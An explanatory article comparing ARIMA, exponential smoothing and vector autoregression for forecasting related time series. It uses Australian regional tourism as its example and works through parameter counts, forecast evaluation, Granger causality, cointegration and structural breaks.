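# Comparing ARIMA, exponential smoothing and vector autoregression for short-horizon forecasts of related time series

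## The three kinds of model and how their forecasts are scored

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the number of nights travellers spend in a region each month. Forecasters have good standard tools for predicting the next few values of a single series, but they often have several series that may help predict one another, such as tourism in neighbouring regions or inflation and unemployment in one country. They can forecast each series from its own past alone, or build one joint model in which every series also depends on the recent past of the others. The joint model uses more information, but it also has many more coefficients to estimate from the same data, and it isn't obvious in advance which matters more.

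Australian tourism is a convenient running example. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly visitor nights (nights that Australians spend away from home) in 77 regions over the 264 months from January 1998 to December 2019. Suppose a tourist board wants to forecast next month's figure for every region. If a busy month in one coastal region tends to come just before a busy month in the next region along the coast, a joint model can use that pattern, but 77 separate models can't. If no such pattern exists, the joint model will still fit some apparent pattern in the noise.

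ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS) model each series separately, while vector autoregression (VAR) models several series jointly. Exponential smoothing dates from the 1950s. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins codified ARIMA modelling in a 1970 textbook. According to Fuleky, in *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics*, the economist Christopher Sims proposed VARs in 1980 as a deliberately modest description of how economic series move together, in place of large theory-driven models whose identifying assumptions he called "incredible".

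### Two models for a single series

Write $y_t$ for the value in month $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ for the part of it that nobody could have predicted from the past: random noise with mean zero, constant variance and no correlation between months. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average) is then

$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q},$$

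where $w_t$ is the series after $d$ rounds of differencing. With $d=0$ it is the series itself, with $d=1$ the change from one month to the next, and with $d=2$ the change in that change. Differencing is there to make the series stationary, meaning roughly that its average, its variance and its correlations over time stay put. The $p$ autoregressive terms carry past values forward and the $q$ moving-average terms carry past forecast errors forward. Seasonal ARIMA models add terms at the seasonal lag (12, for monthly data) and can difference the series against the same month a year earlier.

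ETS models start from a picture of what a series consists of. The simplest has only a level, $\ell_t$, which drifts:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t.$$

The first equation describes the observation, the second describes how the hidden level moves, and the same error appears in both. If the observation is above the forecast, the level rises by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference. With $\alpha = 0$ the level never changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ the forecast is the last observation (the naïve forecast).

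A trend needs a third equation, for the slope $b_t$:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t, \qquad b_t = \phi b_{t-1} + \beta\varepsilon_t.$$

Setting $\phi = 1$ gives Holt's linear trend, whose forecasts rise or fall in a straight line indefinitely. When $\phi$ is below 1, the trend is damped, so each step ahead adds a smaller increment than the last and the forecasts level off. Seasonal versions add one more component, which is updated from the error in the same way.

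ETS stands for error, trend and seasonal, and each of the three can take several forms. Errors can be additive, as above, or multiplicative, meaning they are measured as a percentage of the forecast. For given smoothing weights, the choice of error type changes the prediction intervals but not the point forecasts, according to OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, part of an online textbook by the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos.

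Simple exponential smoothing means forecasting with the level-only model. As an example, a made-up region has a starting level of 100 thousand visitor nights and $\alpha = 0.25$.

| Month | Forecast | Observed | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 108 | 8 | 102 |
| 2 | 102 | 98 | −4 | 101 |
| 3 | 101 | 105 | 4 | 102 |
| 4 | 102 | 110 | 8 | 104 |

The forecast is 104 for month 5 and every month after it, because the model has no trend to extrapolate. This value is a weighted average of the past observations and the starting level. The latest month has a weight of 0.25, and each earlier month has three quarters of the weight of the month after it.

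### Where exponential smoothing and ARIMA coincide

An ARIMA model gives exactly the same answer. Subtract last month's observation equation from this month's:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = (\ell_{t-1} - \ell_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

The level moved by $\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}$ between those two months, so the right-hand side becomes $\varepsilon_t + (\alpha - 1)\varepsilon_{t-1}$. That is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with no constant and $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$. In the example $\theta_1 = -0.75$, and the ARIMA forecast for month 5 is the last observation plus $\theta_1$ times the last error: $110 - 0.75 \times 8 = 104$. (Sign conventions differ here. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* puts a minus sign in front of the moving-average term, which turns the same relation into $\theta = 1 - \alpha$.)

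The trend models also have ARIMA equivalents. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* gives the full list for models with additive components. Holt's linear trend matches ARIMA(0,2,2) with $\theta_1 = \alpha + \beta - 2$ and $\theta_2 = 1 - \alpha$. The damped trend matches ARIMA(1,1,2) with $\phi_1 = \phi$, $\theta_1 = \alpha + \phi\beta - 1 - \phi$ and $\theta_2 = (1-\alpha)\phi$. An additive seasonal model for monthly data corresponds to a seasonal ARIMA with 12 or 13 moving-average terms, but two or three smoothing weights determine all their coefficients.

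Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call it a myth that ETS models are all special cases of ARIMA. ETS models with multiplicative parts, such as one in which December always runs 30% above the level, have no ARIMA counterpart. Fitting an ARIMA to the logarithms gets close, but it is a different model. Conversely, every ETS model is non-stationary, so stationary ARIMA models have no ETS equivalent. The practical difference is whether forecasts return to an average. A first-order autoregression with mean 100, coefficient 0.5 and a last observation of 110 forecasts 105, then 102.5, then 101.25. Simple exponential smoothing has no mean to return to, so its forecasts stay flat.

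Even equivalent models, such as simple exponential smoothing and ARIMA(0,1,1), can give different forecasts in software. Programs usually keep the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, whereas the usual condition on an ARIMA(0,1,1), that $\theta_1$ lie between −1 and 1, would allow any $\alpha$ from 0 to 2. The two kinds of program also handle the start of the series differently. So when ARIMA and ETS forecasts of a plain, non-seasonal series disagree, the cause is often how a person or an algorithm, such as R's `auto.arima()` or `ets()`, chose and estimated the model, rather than a deep difference between the families.

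### The joint model, and how fast it grows

A VAR($p$) for $K$ series stacks the values for month $t$ into a vector $\mathbf{y}_t$ and regresses it on the previous $p$ vectors:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{c} + A_1\mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \dots + A_p\mathbf{y}_{t-p} + \mathbf{u}_t.$$

Each $A_i$ is a $K \times K$ table of coefficients. The entry in row 1, column 2 of $A_1$ is the effect of last month's value of series 2 on this month's value of series 1. The errors in $\mathbf{u}_t$ are uncorrelated over time, but errors in the same month may be correlated across series. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Vector autoregressive models* gives a slightly more general form that can include trends or seasonal dummy variables as well as the constant. Each equation is estimated separately by ordinary least squares. If the series aren't stationary, forecasters usually difference them first. Cointegrated series,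 which are individually nonstationary but keep a stable relation with each other, instead need a variant with an error-correction term.

Here is a system of two regions, with both series as deviations from their averages:

$$a_t = 0.5a_{t-1} + 0.3b_{t-1} + u_{1,t}, \qquad b_t = 0.6b_{t-1} + u_{2,t}.$$

Suppose region A is at its average this month and region B is 10 above its own. The VAR forecast for A next month is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 10 = 3$ above average. A first-order autoregression on A alone would forecast the average, because it uses only A's latest value, which is average.

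If all the cross-series coefficients are zero, a VAR reduces to $K$ separate autoregressions, not $K$ ARIMA or ETS models, because it has no moving-average terms. It can only approximate the exponential smoothing forecast in the table above, and it needs many lags to do so. A VARMA model includes both cross-series and moving-average terms by adding past error vectors, $M_1\mathbf{u}_{t-1} + \dots + M_q\mathbf{u}_{t-q}$, to the right-hand side of the VAR. Vector versions of exponential smoothing also exist. VARMA models are harder to specify and estimate, and OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* attributes the dominance of VARs in forecasting to their relative simplicity. Switching from ARIMA to a VAR therefore adds the other series and drops the moving-average terms at the same time.

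The joint model's disadvantage is how quickly its number of coefficients grows as series are added. A VAR with $K$ series and $p$ lags has $K + pK^2$ coefficients, while the total for separate models grows only in proportion to $K$. The counts in the table exclude error variances, include the starting level and slope as ETS parameters, and ignore seasonality.

| Model | $K=2$ | $K=10$ | $K=70$ |
|---|---|---|---|
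| Separate ARIMA(1,1,1) with a constant | 6 | 30 | 210 |
| Separate damped-trend ETS | 10 | 50 | 350 |
| VAR(1) | 6 | 110 | 4,970 |
| VAR(3) | 14 | 310 | 14,770 |
| VARMA(1,1) | 10 | 210 | 9,870 |

Monthly seasonality would add 12 parameters per series to the ETS row (a smoothing weight and 11 free starting values) and 11 dummy coefficients per series to a VAR. These additions would hardly change the comparison at the right-hand end of the table.

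For two series the gap is small. A VAR has 6 coefficients with one lag and 14 with three, compared with 6 for the separate ARIMA models and 10 for the separate ETS models. For 70 series the VAR is much larger, and least squares estimation depends on the number of coefficients in each equation relative to the number of observations. A three-lag VAR on 70 series has 211 coefficients per equation. The first 84 months of the tourism data provide only 81 observations, because the first three months supply the lags, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Even a one-lag VAR on all 77 regions has 78 coefficients per equation and only 83 usable months.

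Forecasters respond by keeping $K$ small, forcing many coefficients to zero, or using shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards a simple benchmark. The number of lags also matters, and standard criteria for choosing it can give very different results. For quarterly changes in US consumption and income, OTexts reports five lags under one information criterion (AICc) and one lag under another (BIC), which means 22 coefficients or 6.

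### Forecasting more than one step ahead

A base forecast is one that comes straight from any of these models, before anyone combines or adjusts it. To forecast the next month, we put the latest values into the model's equation and set the future error to zero. There are two ways to forecast two months ahead.

An iterated (or recursive) forecast feeds the one-step forecast back into the model as if it were data. In the two-region example, the one-step forecasts are 3 for A and $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ for B, so the two-step forecast for A is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.3$. ARIMA, ETS and VAR forecasts normally work this way. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon. In the example, the two-step regression predicts A's value two months ahead from this month's values of A and B. With unlimited data from that system, the coefficients would be 0.25 for A and 0.33 for B, and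 the forecast would again be 3.3.

Iterated and direct forecasts differ when data are limited. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, gives the usual position for linear models, which is that iterating uses the data more efficiently if the one-step model is right, but direct forecasts are more robust if it is wrong. People often shorten this to saying that iterated forecasts are biased and direct forecasts are noisy.

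Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, object to the short version. Take a one-step model with two lags, $\hat{y}_{t+1} = b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$. Iterating it once gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_t + b_1 b_2\,y_{t-1}.$$

They prove that for any pair of coefficients a direct two-step regression might have, some choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$ reproduces it. In that sense, iterating adds no bias. This is correct, but it concerns only what the iterated model can represent. Nearly all forecasters pick $b_1$ and $b_2$ by minimising one-step errors. When the model is wrong, this generally doesn't give the pair that is best two steps ahead, so the older advice about misspecification still holds.

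In their simulations, iterated forecasts tended to do better when most of the noise came from the process itself, and direct forecasts did better when most of it came from measurement error, because measurement error biases the one-step coefficients. This is relevant to the tourism figures because visitor nights come from a survey and so presumably contain a fair amount of sampling error, especially in small regions.

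### Testing on data the model hasn't seen

A model's fit to its training data is a poor guide to its forecast accuracy. Information criteria correct for this within a family of models, but you can't use them to compare ARIMA with ETS, because the likelihood is computed differently in the two families. In an OTexts example using Australian cement production, the ARIMA model fitted 20 years of quarterly training data slightly better than the ETS model (root mean squared error 0.1001 against 0.1022), but the ETS model forecast the following 25 quarters more accurately (0.1839 against 0.1996).

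With a single split like that, an outlier or a sudden shift in the test period can make a poor model look good, as Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin*. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from many end dates. In a typical example, Yang and colleagues fitted tourism models to the first 84 months (to December 2004) and forecast the next 12, then added one month to the training data, refitted and forecast again, until the data ran out. This gave 169 forecasts per region at each horizon from 1 to 12 months. Their training window expanded at each step, whereas a rolling window drops the oldest month as it adds a new one, which suits series whose behaviour has changed. With either window, neighbouring origins share most of their data, and their forecast periods overlap at longer horizons, so 169 origins provide much less evidence than 169 independent trials would.

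Every step that uses the data, including scaling and smoothing, has to be repeated separately on each training window. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) illustrates why with a simulated random walk, for which the naïve forecast is the best possible. The paper tests a method that decomposes the series into smoother components before forecasting, using 50 origins and a horizon of 20 steps. When each training window was decomposed separately, the method's root mean squared error was 5.65, against 3.46 for the naïve forecast. When the whole series was decomposed once before splitting, the error fell to 3.12, below that of the naïve forecast, because information from the future had leaked into the training windows.

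### Scoring the errors

The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between outcome and forecast, and its square root (RMSE) is in the units of the data. Both suit models fitted by least squares, since minimising squared error means forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Minimising absolute error means forecasting the median, which differs from the mean when the data are skewed, so a forecast can be ideal on one measure and mediocre on the other. However, Hewamalage and colleagues cite evidence that with large samples most measures agree on which methods are best.

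The trouble with MSE for many series is scale. A region with two million visitor nights a month will swamp one with twenty thousand. One remedy is to standardise the series first. Another is a percentage measure such as the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), the average of

$$\frac{200\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}.$$

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error isn't actually symmetric. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5 and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5, so the measure gives a lower error to a forecast that is too high than to one that is too low by the same amount. It is also unstable near zero, and undefined when the outcome and forecast are both zero.

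Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to avoid this. It divides the mean absolute forecast error by the mean absolute error of one-step naïve forecasts within the training data. In the smoothing example, the naïve errors over the four months were 10, 7 and 5, which average 7.33. If month 5 turns out to be 115, the forecast of 104 misses by 11, and the scaled error is 1.5. The squared error is 121 and the sMAPE is about 10. For seasonal data, the naïve forecast is usually the value from the same season a year before. A score above 1 isn't necessarily bad, because the denominator is the same however far ahead the forecast is, and forecasting six months ahead is harder than forecasting one. If a series barely moved in the training period and then jumped, the small denominator gives it a huge MASE, which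 can dominate an average over all the series.

Ranks get round that. For each series, rank the competing methods from best to worst, then average each method's ranks over the series. No single disaster can count for much. But ranks also ignore how large the differences are, and so they can disagree with average error. Take five regions and these invented MASE values:

| Region | Separate models | VAR |
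|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Average MASE | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Average rank | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The VAR is slightly better in four regions and much worse in the fifth, so it ranks better but has a larger average error. A tourist board should judge by average error if it pays for every misplaced hotel bed, and by ranks if it wants the method most likely to do better in a typical region.

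Hyndman and Koehler also object that a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose the table included four more methods, each worse than both models in regions 1 to 4 and between them in region 5. The VAR would drop from second to sixth in region 5, so its average rank would become 2.0, while that of the separate models would stay at 1.8. The separate models would then rank ahead of the VAR, even though neither model's forecasts had changed.

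Average ranks remain popular partly because they come with significance tests. Yang and colleagues, for example, treat each series as one observation and use a Friedman test, followed by a Nemenyi test, to see which methods differ by more than chance. These tests assume that the series are independent of one another. That assumption is doubtful for related series, since an unexpected change in one region often occurs in neighbouring regions in the same month. The tests then tend to overstate the evidence that the methods differ.

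## When other series help a forecast, and what using them costs

A second series improves the point forecast of the first only if its past contains information about the first series' future that the first series' own past lacks. Correlation alone isn't enough. For example, two neighbouring regions may have strongly correlated visitor numbers because they share the same weather and school holidays. Next month's weather will affect both regions, but this month's figure for one is no more useful for predicting that weather than this month's figure for the other.

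### Granger causality

Clive Granger formalised this idea in 1969. As *grangersearch* (2026), a paper on software for running the tests, sets it out, a stationary series $X$ Granger-causes another stationary series $Y$ if

$$\sigma^2(Y_t \mid Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2}, \dots) > \sigma^2(Y_t \mid Y_{t-1}, Y_{t-2}, \dots, X_{t-1}, X_{t-2}, \dots),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of the best linear forecast from the information after the bar. The word "causes" is misleading. Hotel bookings in March probably Granger-cause visitor nights in April, although nobody goes on holiday because of the booking statistics. For forecasting this doesn't matter.

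In a two-series VAR, $X$ does not Granger-cause $Y$ if every coefficient on past $X$ in the equation for $Y$ is zero. The model represents same-date correlation separately, in the covariance matrix of the errors. Suppose two regions each follow their own autoregression with coefficient 0.5, and their errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The two series then also have a correlation of 0.9, but the best forecast for region A is half its latest value, regardless of region B's values.

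The error correlation matters for other purposes. The one-step forecast error for the two regions' total has a variance of 3.8, against 2 if the errors were independent, so a prediction interval that ignores the correlation is much too narrow. If region B publishes its figures a week before region A, a forecaster can use B's figure to predict A's for the same month. When the equations contain different predictors, estimating them together can make the coefficient estimates more precise.

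### A worked example

Take the system

$$y_{1,t} = 0.5y_{1,t-1} + 0.5y_{2,t-1} + e_{1,t}, \qquad y_{2,t} = e_{2,t},$$

where the errors are independent of each other and over time, with variance 1. The same-date correlation between the two series is zero, because this month's shock to $y_2$ doesn't reach $y_1$ until next month. Anyone who screened for useful predictors with a table of same-date correlations would throw $y_2$ away.

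With known coefficients, the VAR forecast of $y_1$ one step ahead misses only $e_{1,t+1}$, so its MSE is 1. To find the best forecast from $y_1$ alone, substitute the second equation into the first:

$$y_{1,t} = 0.5y_{1,t-1} + (e_{1,t} + 0.5e_{2,t-1}).$$

The bracket has variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. Each shock appears in only one month's bracket, so the bracket is uncorrelated over time and $y_1$ is exactly a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). No ARIMA model can forecast $y_1$ with an error variance below 1.25.

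Simple exponential smoothing does worse. The variance of $y_1$ is $1.25/(1-0.25) = 5/3$, and its correlation with its own value $k$ months earlier is $0.5^k$. In units of that variance, the smoothed level has variance $\alpha(3-\alpha)/[(2-\alpha)(1+\alpha)]$ and covariance $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ with the next observation. The one-step MSE is therefore

$$\frac{5}{3}\left[1 - \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{(2-\alpha)(1+\alpha)}\right],$$

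which is smallest at $\alpha = 0.5$, where it equals $40/27$, or about 1.48.

Two steps ahead, the VAR's forecast error also includes the shocks from the intervening month. The error is $e_{1,t+2} + 0.5e_{1,t+1} + 0.5e_{2,t+1}$, so the MSE is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$. The AR(1)'s MSE is $1.25(1 + 0.25) = 1.5625$. Three steps ahead, the VAR's MSE rises by two further terms of 0.0625 to 1.625, and the AR(1)'s is $1.25(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) \approx 1.641$.

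| Steps ahead | VAR | AR(1) | Exponential smoothing ($\alpha=0.5$) | VAR's lead over AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.481 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.563 | 2.037 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.625 | 1.641 | 2.315 | 1% |

The VAR's MSE is lower than the AR(1)'s by $0.25^h$ at horizon $h$. The latest value of $y_2$ affects next month's $y_1$, the effect then halves each month, and later values of $y_2$ are unpredictable. Both forecasts soon approach the mean, and their MSEs approach 1.667. This convergence also makes gains hard to detect in real comparisons. In the simulations of *A Comparison of Some Out-of-sample Tests of Predictability in Iterated Multi-step-ahead Forecasts*, the tests tended to lose power as the horizon grew.

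Exponential smoothing forecasts don't revert to the mean, so from two steps ahead they are less accurate than forecasting the average every time. In a comparison with exponential smoothing alone, the VAR would lead by 32% at one step and 30% at three steps. Nearly all of the three-step lead comes from the VAR's reversion to the mean, which the AR(1) shares, but a reader who saw only that comparison might credit the second series with the whole lead.

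### What each extra series costs

So far the coefficients have been known. In practice forecasters estimate them, and each one adds some error to the forecast. An equation in a VAR with $K$ series, $p$ lags and a constant has $Kp+1$ coefficients. With $T$ observations, estimating each of them adds about $1/T$ of the error variance to the one-step MSE, so the total grows by the factor

$$1 + \frac{Kp+1}{T}.$$

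This large-sample approximation doesn't depend on whether the coefficients are large, small or zero. Samaranayake and Hasza (1988), in *Properties of Predictors for Multivariate Autoregressive Models with Estimated Parameters*, derived a similar expansion for stationary systems with normal errors, in the realistic case where the same data are used for estimation and forecasting. With three series, eight lags and 52 usable quarters, the factor is 1.48, which is enough to cancel a 30% gain.

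In the worked example, suppose $T = 100$. The AR(1) has two coefficients, so its MSE rises from 1.25 to $1.25 \times 1.02 = 1.275$. A two-series VAR(1) has three, and its MSE is 1.03. If the added series carry no information about $y_1$, the VAR(1) has an MSE of 1.27 with 26 series and 1.28 with 27, so it beats the AR(1) only up to $K = 26$. With two lags, the limit is $K = 13$. The limit is also lower at longer horizons, because the gain from $y_2$ shrinks faster than the error added by estimating the coefficients. If the added series are pure noise, the corresponding two-step approximation gives the VAR(1) a limit of 13 series.

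These limits are generous, because the approximation understates the cost when $Kp$ is large relative to $T$. Ordinary regression gives an idea of how much. If the predictors are normally distributed and independent from one observation to the next, the exact factor is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)\frac{T-2}{T-Kp-2}.$$

Lagged values aren't independent in this way, so for a VAR it is only a guide.

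| Series in a VAR(1), $T=100$ | Large-sample approximation | Exact regression formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 26 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
| 90 | 1.91 | 12.37 |

Under the regression formula, the VAR(1) becomes less accurate than the AR(1) beyond 20 series rather than 26. For a one-lag VAR on all 77 Australian tourism regions, with 83 usable months, the approximation gives a factor of 1.94 and the regression formula gives about 20.

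Small systems avoid most of these problems. *Naïve, ARIMA, nonparametric, transfer function and VAR models* (2004) found that, in rolling short-term forecasts, bivariate models, including VARs, reduced RMSE further than single-series models did. For large systems, a common method besides shrinkage is to condense hundreds of variables into a few factors by principal components and put those factors in the VAR, as *Forecasting* describes.

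### Every series in a VAR has an ARMA model of its own

ARIMA can still be the right model for each series even if a VAR generated the data. In the worked example, $y_1$ was exactly an AR(1). More generally, it is often possible to solve a joint system for the process that each variable follows by itself, and the result has ARMA form (ARIMA without the differencing). The statistician Maurice Quenouille noted this in 1957, and Zellner and Palm applied it to economic models in the 1970s. The resulting equations are the "final equations" of the economist Jan Tinbergen. Wallis (1977), in *Multiple Time Series Analysis and the Final Form of Econometric Models*, similarly treated single-series ARMA models as a form of solution of the whole system.

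The algebra is simple in the two-region system of the previous section, $a_t = 0.5a_{t-1} + 0.3b_{t-1} + u_{1,t}$ and $b_t = 0.6b_{t-1} + u_{2,t}$. Take the equation for region A and subtract 0.6 times the same equation one month earlier. Region B then enters only as $b_{t-1} - 0.6b_{t-2}$, which is $u_{2,t-1}$, so

$$a_t = 1.1a_{t-1} - 0.3a_{t-2} + u_{1,t} - 0.6u_{1,t-1} + 0.3u_{2,t-1}.$$

Region B no longer appears in the equation. The sum of the three error terms is correlated with its value one month earlier but not with any older value, so it can be written as a first-order moving average. If the original errors are independent with variance 1, the sum has variance 1.45 and a one-month covariance of −0.6. A moving average with $\theta_1 = -0.53$ and an error variance of 1.13 matches both numbers.

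Region A therefore follows an ARMA(2,1), and its best one-step forecast from its own past has an MSE of 1.13, compared with 1.00 for the VAR. The ARMA model correctly describes region A but uses less information than the VAR. For $K$ series with $p$ lags, the same elimination gives at most $Kp$ autoregressive and $(K-1)p$ moving-average terms. Often many of these terms cancel or are close to zero, and a short ARIMA model is then a good approximation.

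Omitting a relevant series from a VAR causes the same difficulty, because the remaining series generally follow a VARMA rather than a VAR. This may partly explain why Athanasopoulos and Vahid, cited in *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models* (2024), found that VARMA models forecast several macroeconomic data sets more accurately than VARs.

### Judging the gain in advance

The univariate model can even limit how much a joint model could gain. Mitchell, Robertson and Wright (2018), in *R2 bounds for predictive models*, wanted to explain why multivariate models have struggled to beat univariate ones consistently in macroeconomics. They assume a stationary series generated by a linear system and derive bounds on its one-step predictability. In terms of error variances, their result is

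$$\sigma^2_{\text{ARMA}}\prod_i \theta_i^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2_{\text{true model}} \;\le\; \sigma^2_{\text{ARMA}},$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the factors of the ARMA model's moving-average part.

When simple exponential smoothing is the best univariate method for a series, the series' monthly changes are a moving average with $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$. Even the true multivariate model could then reduce the one-step MSE by at most $1 - \theta_1^2$, which is 19% when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 44% when $\alpha = 0.25$.

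This follows from splitting each change into a predictable and an unpredictable part. Successive changes in such a series are negatively correlated. If the predictable parts are uncorrelated over time, that negative correlation must come from a correlation between this month's unpredictable part and next month's predictable part. The unpredictable part can't be tiny, or successive changes would be too weakly correlated.

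The limit depends on the assumption that the series' own ARMA model reflects all the dynamics of the system that predicts it, with nothing cancelling out. A forecaster can't verify this from one series. The limit also places no restriction on the worked example, because the moving-average coefficient there is zero, which makes the lower bound zero.

Building a full dynamic model of many series is laborious, so Peña and Sánchez (2007), in *Measuring the Advantages of Multivariate vs. Univariate Forecasts*, propose a simple procedure for estimating beforehand how much precision it would add over univariate forecasts. The procedure uses data on the related series. In the worked example, this gain is the 20% reduction in one-step MSE. They describe their estimator as consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows, and they illustrate its performance with simulations.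 Consistency does not guarantee an accurate estimate from a short sample, where a gain of a few per cent is hard to distinguish from noise.

Arbués (2010), in *Determining the MSE-optimal cross section to forecast*, shows how hard it is to tell whether a second series helps. He simulated a system close to the worked example, except that the second series has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5 and its effect on the first is $b$. In each of 5,000 runs, he used a criterion based on forecast errors plus a penalty for extra series to decide whether to include the second one. With $b = 0.2$, including it reduces the one-step MSE by about 5% when the coefficients are known. Using a penalty like that of BIC, he included it in 55% of runs at $T = 100$ and 98% at $T = 400$. When $b$ was zero, he wrongly included it in 3.5% of runs at $T = 100$ and 1.4% at $T = 400$.

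So with 100 observations, the procedure often left out a series worth including. At $b = 0.1$ it chose the second series in only 16% of runs, but the omissions made little difference because including that series improves forecasts by about 1.3%, while estimating the additional coefficient worsens them by about 1%.

Many forecasters instead use a Granger-causality test for this choice. It tests whether coefficients differ from zero, which isn't quite the same as whether the estimated model will forecast better. Arbués also examined whether unemployment helps predict changes in US core inflation, using quarterly data from 1958 to 1998. The Granger statistic was 15.1, far above the critical value of 2.7. On forecasts from 1987 onwards, a Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the two models' errors directly, gave 0.55 against a critical value of 1.645, so it showed no significant improvement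 from including unemployment. Two other out-of-sample tests, designed for the case where one model contains the other, did favour including it.

A Granger test can also be misleading because it gives the same answer for every horizon. Arbués simulates a system in which the second series affects the first only through last month's shock, so it helps forecasts one step ahead but is useless at two steps or more. In that simulation, choosing a model by the Granger test gave very bad results at the longer horizons when the fitted autoregressions were misspecified.

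### Unit roots and cointegration

A random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a new shock, is the simplest series with a unit root. Many economic series behave roughly like this. ARIMA models with one difference and simple exponential smoothing both impose the unit root, but a VAR fitted to undifferenced data has to estimate it. In small samples, least squares tends to underestimate the coefficient on the previous value. For a random walk of 100 observations, an autoregression with a constant gives about 0.95 on average instead of 1. With a coefficient of 0.95, an iterated forecast 12 steps ahead moves nearly halfway from the last value to an estimated mean, although a random walk has no fixed mean.

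Estimation error can make separate models forecast better than a VAR even when the VAR is correctly specified, but this effect shrinks with more data. Samaranayake and Hasza showed that least-squares VAR forecasts are asymptotically equivalent to the optimal ones unless the system is explosive.

Differencing the series first avoids the problem, but it is costly if they are cointegrated. Change the worked example so that $y_2$ is a random walk:

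$$y_{1,t} = 0.5y_{1,t-1} + 0.5y_{2,t-1} + e_{1,t}, \qquad y_{2,t} = y_{2,t-1} + e_{2,t}.$$

Both series now wander without limit, but the gap between them, $g_t = y_{1,t} - y_{2,t}$, follows a stationary autoregression with coefficient 0.5. The first equation becomes $y_{1,t} - y_{1,t-1} = -0.5g_{t-1} + e_{1,t}$. Each month $y_1$ closes half the gap, which is why economists call this an error-correction model. By itself, $y_1$ follows an ARIMA(1,1,1) with $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_1 = -0.61$. With known coefficients, the MSEs are:

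| Steps ahead | Error-correction model | ARIMA(1,1,1) | Joint model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.94 | 49% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 4.09 | 48% |
| 12 | 10.67 | 13.23 | 19% |

In the stationary example, the joint model's lead had almost vanished by the third step. Here it is still 19% twelve months ahead, because $y_2$ helps predict where $y_1$ is heading and doesn't revert to a mean. A VAR in differences with one lag has a one-step MSE of 1.40. It beats ARIMA, but by much less than the joint model does, because differencing removes the gap from the equation and one lag of changes recovers only part of it.

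### Structural breaks

These advantages all depend on the system staying the same after estimation. *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Modelling* draws on work by Michael Clements and David Hendry to argue that this condition determines whether error-correction models or differenced VARs forecast better. If the parameters stay constant, the error-correction model should be more accurate because the differenced VAR is misspecified. But economies often change, and frequent shifts favour the differenced models.

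In the cointegrated example, suppose the normal gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ rises permanently from 0 to $m$, perhaps because of a new tax. The error-correction model keeps forecasting a return to the old gap, so once $y_1$ has settled at its new position, the one-step forecasts are off by $0.5m$ on average and the model's MSE becomes $1 + 0.25m^2$. The differenced VAR and the ARIMA model contain no normal gap. Their errors are larger during the adjustment, but afterwards their MSEs return to 1.40 and 1.64. With $m = 2$, the error-correction model has an MSE of 2.00, the worst of the three. A shift of 1.6, about one standard deviation of the gap, eliminates its 39% advantage over ARIMA.

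Breaks in the link between series can do the same. In the original stationary example, suppose $y_2$ stops affecting $y_1$ after the forecaster has estimated the models. The VAR continues to add $0.5y_2$, which is now pure noise, so its one-step MSE rises to 1.25. The AR(1)'s MSE falls to 1.00, which was the VAR's MSE before the break.

Whether a break favours separate models depends on whether it changes the relation between the series or only the path of the predictor. If the relation holds and the mean of $y_2$ jumps by $m$, the VAR's one-step MSE for $y_1$ stays at 1.00 because the latest data it uses include the jump. The AR(1) does not use $y_2$, and its MSE rises to $1.25 + 0.25m^2$.

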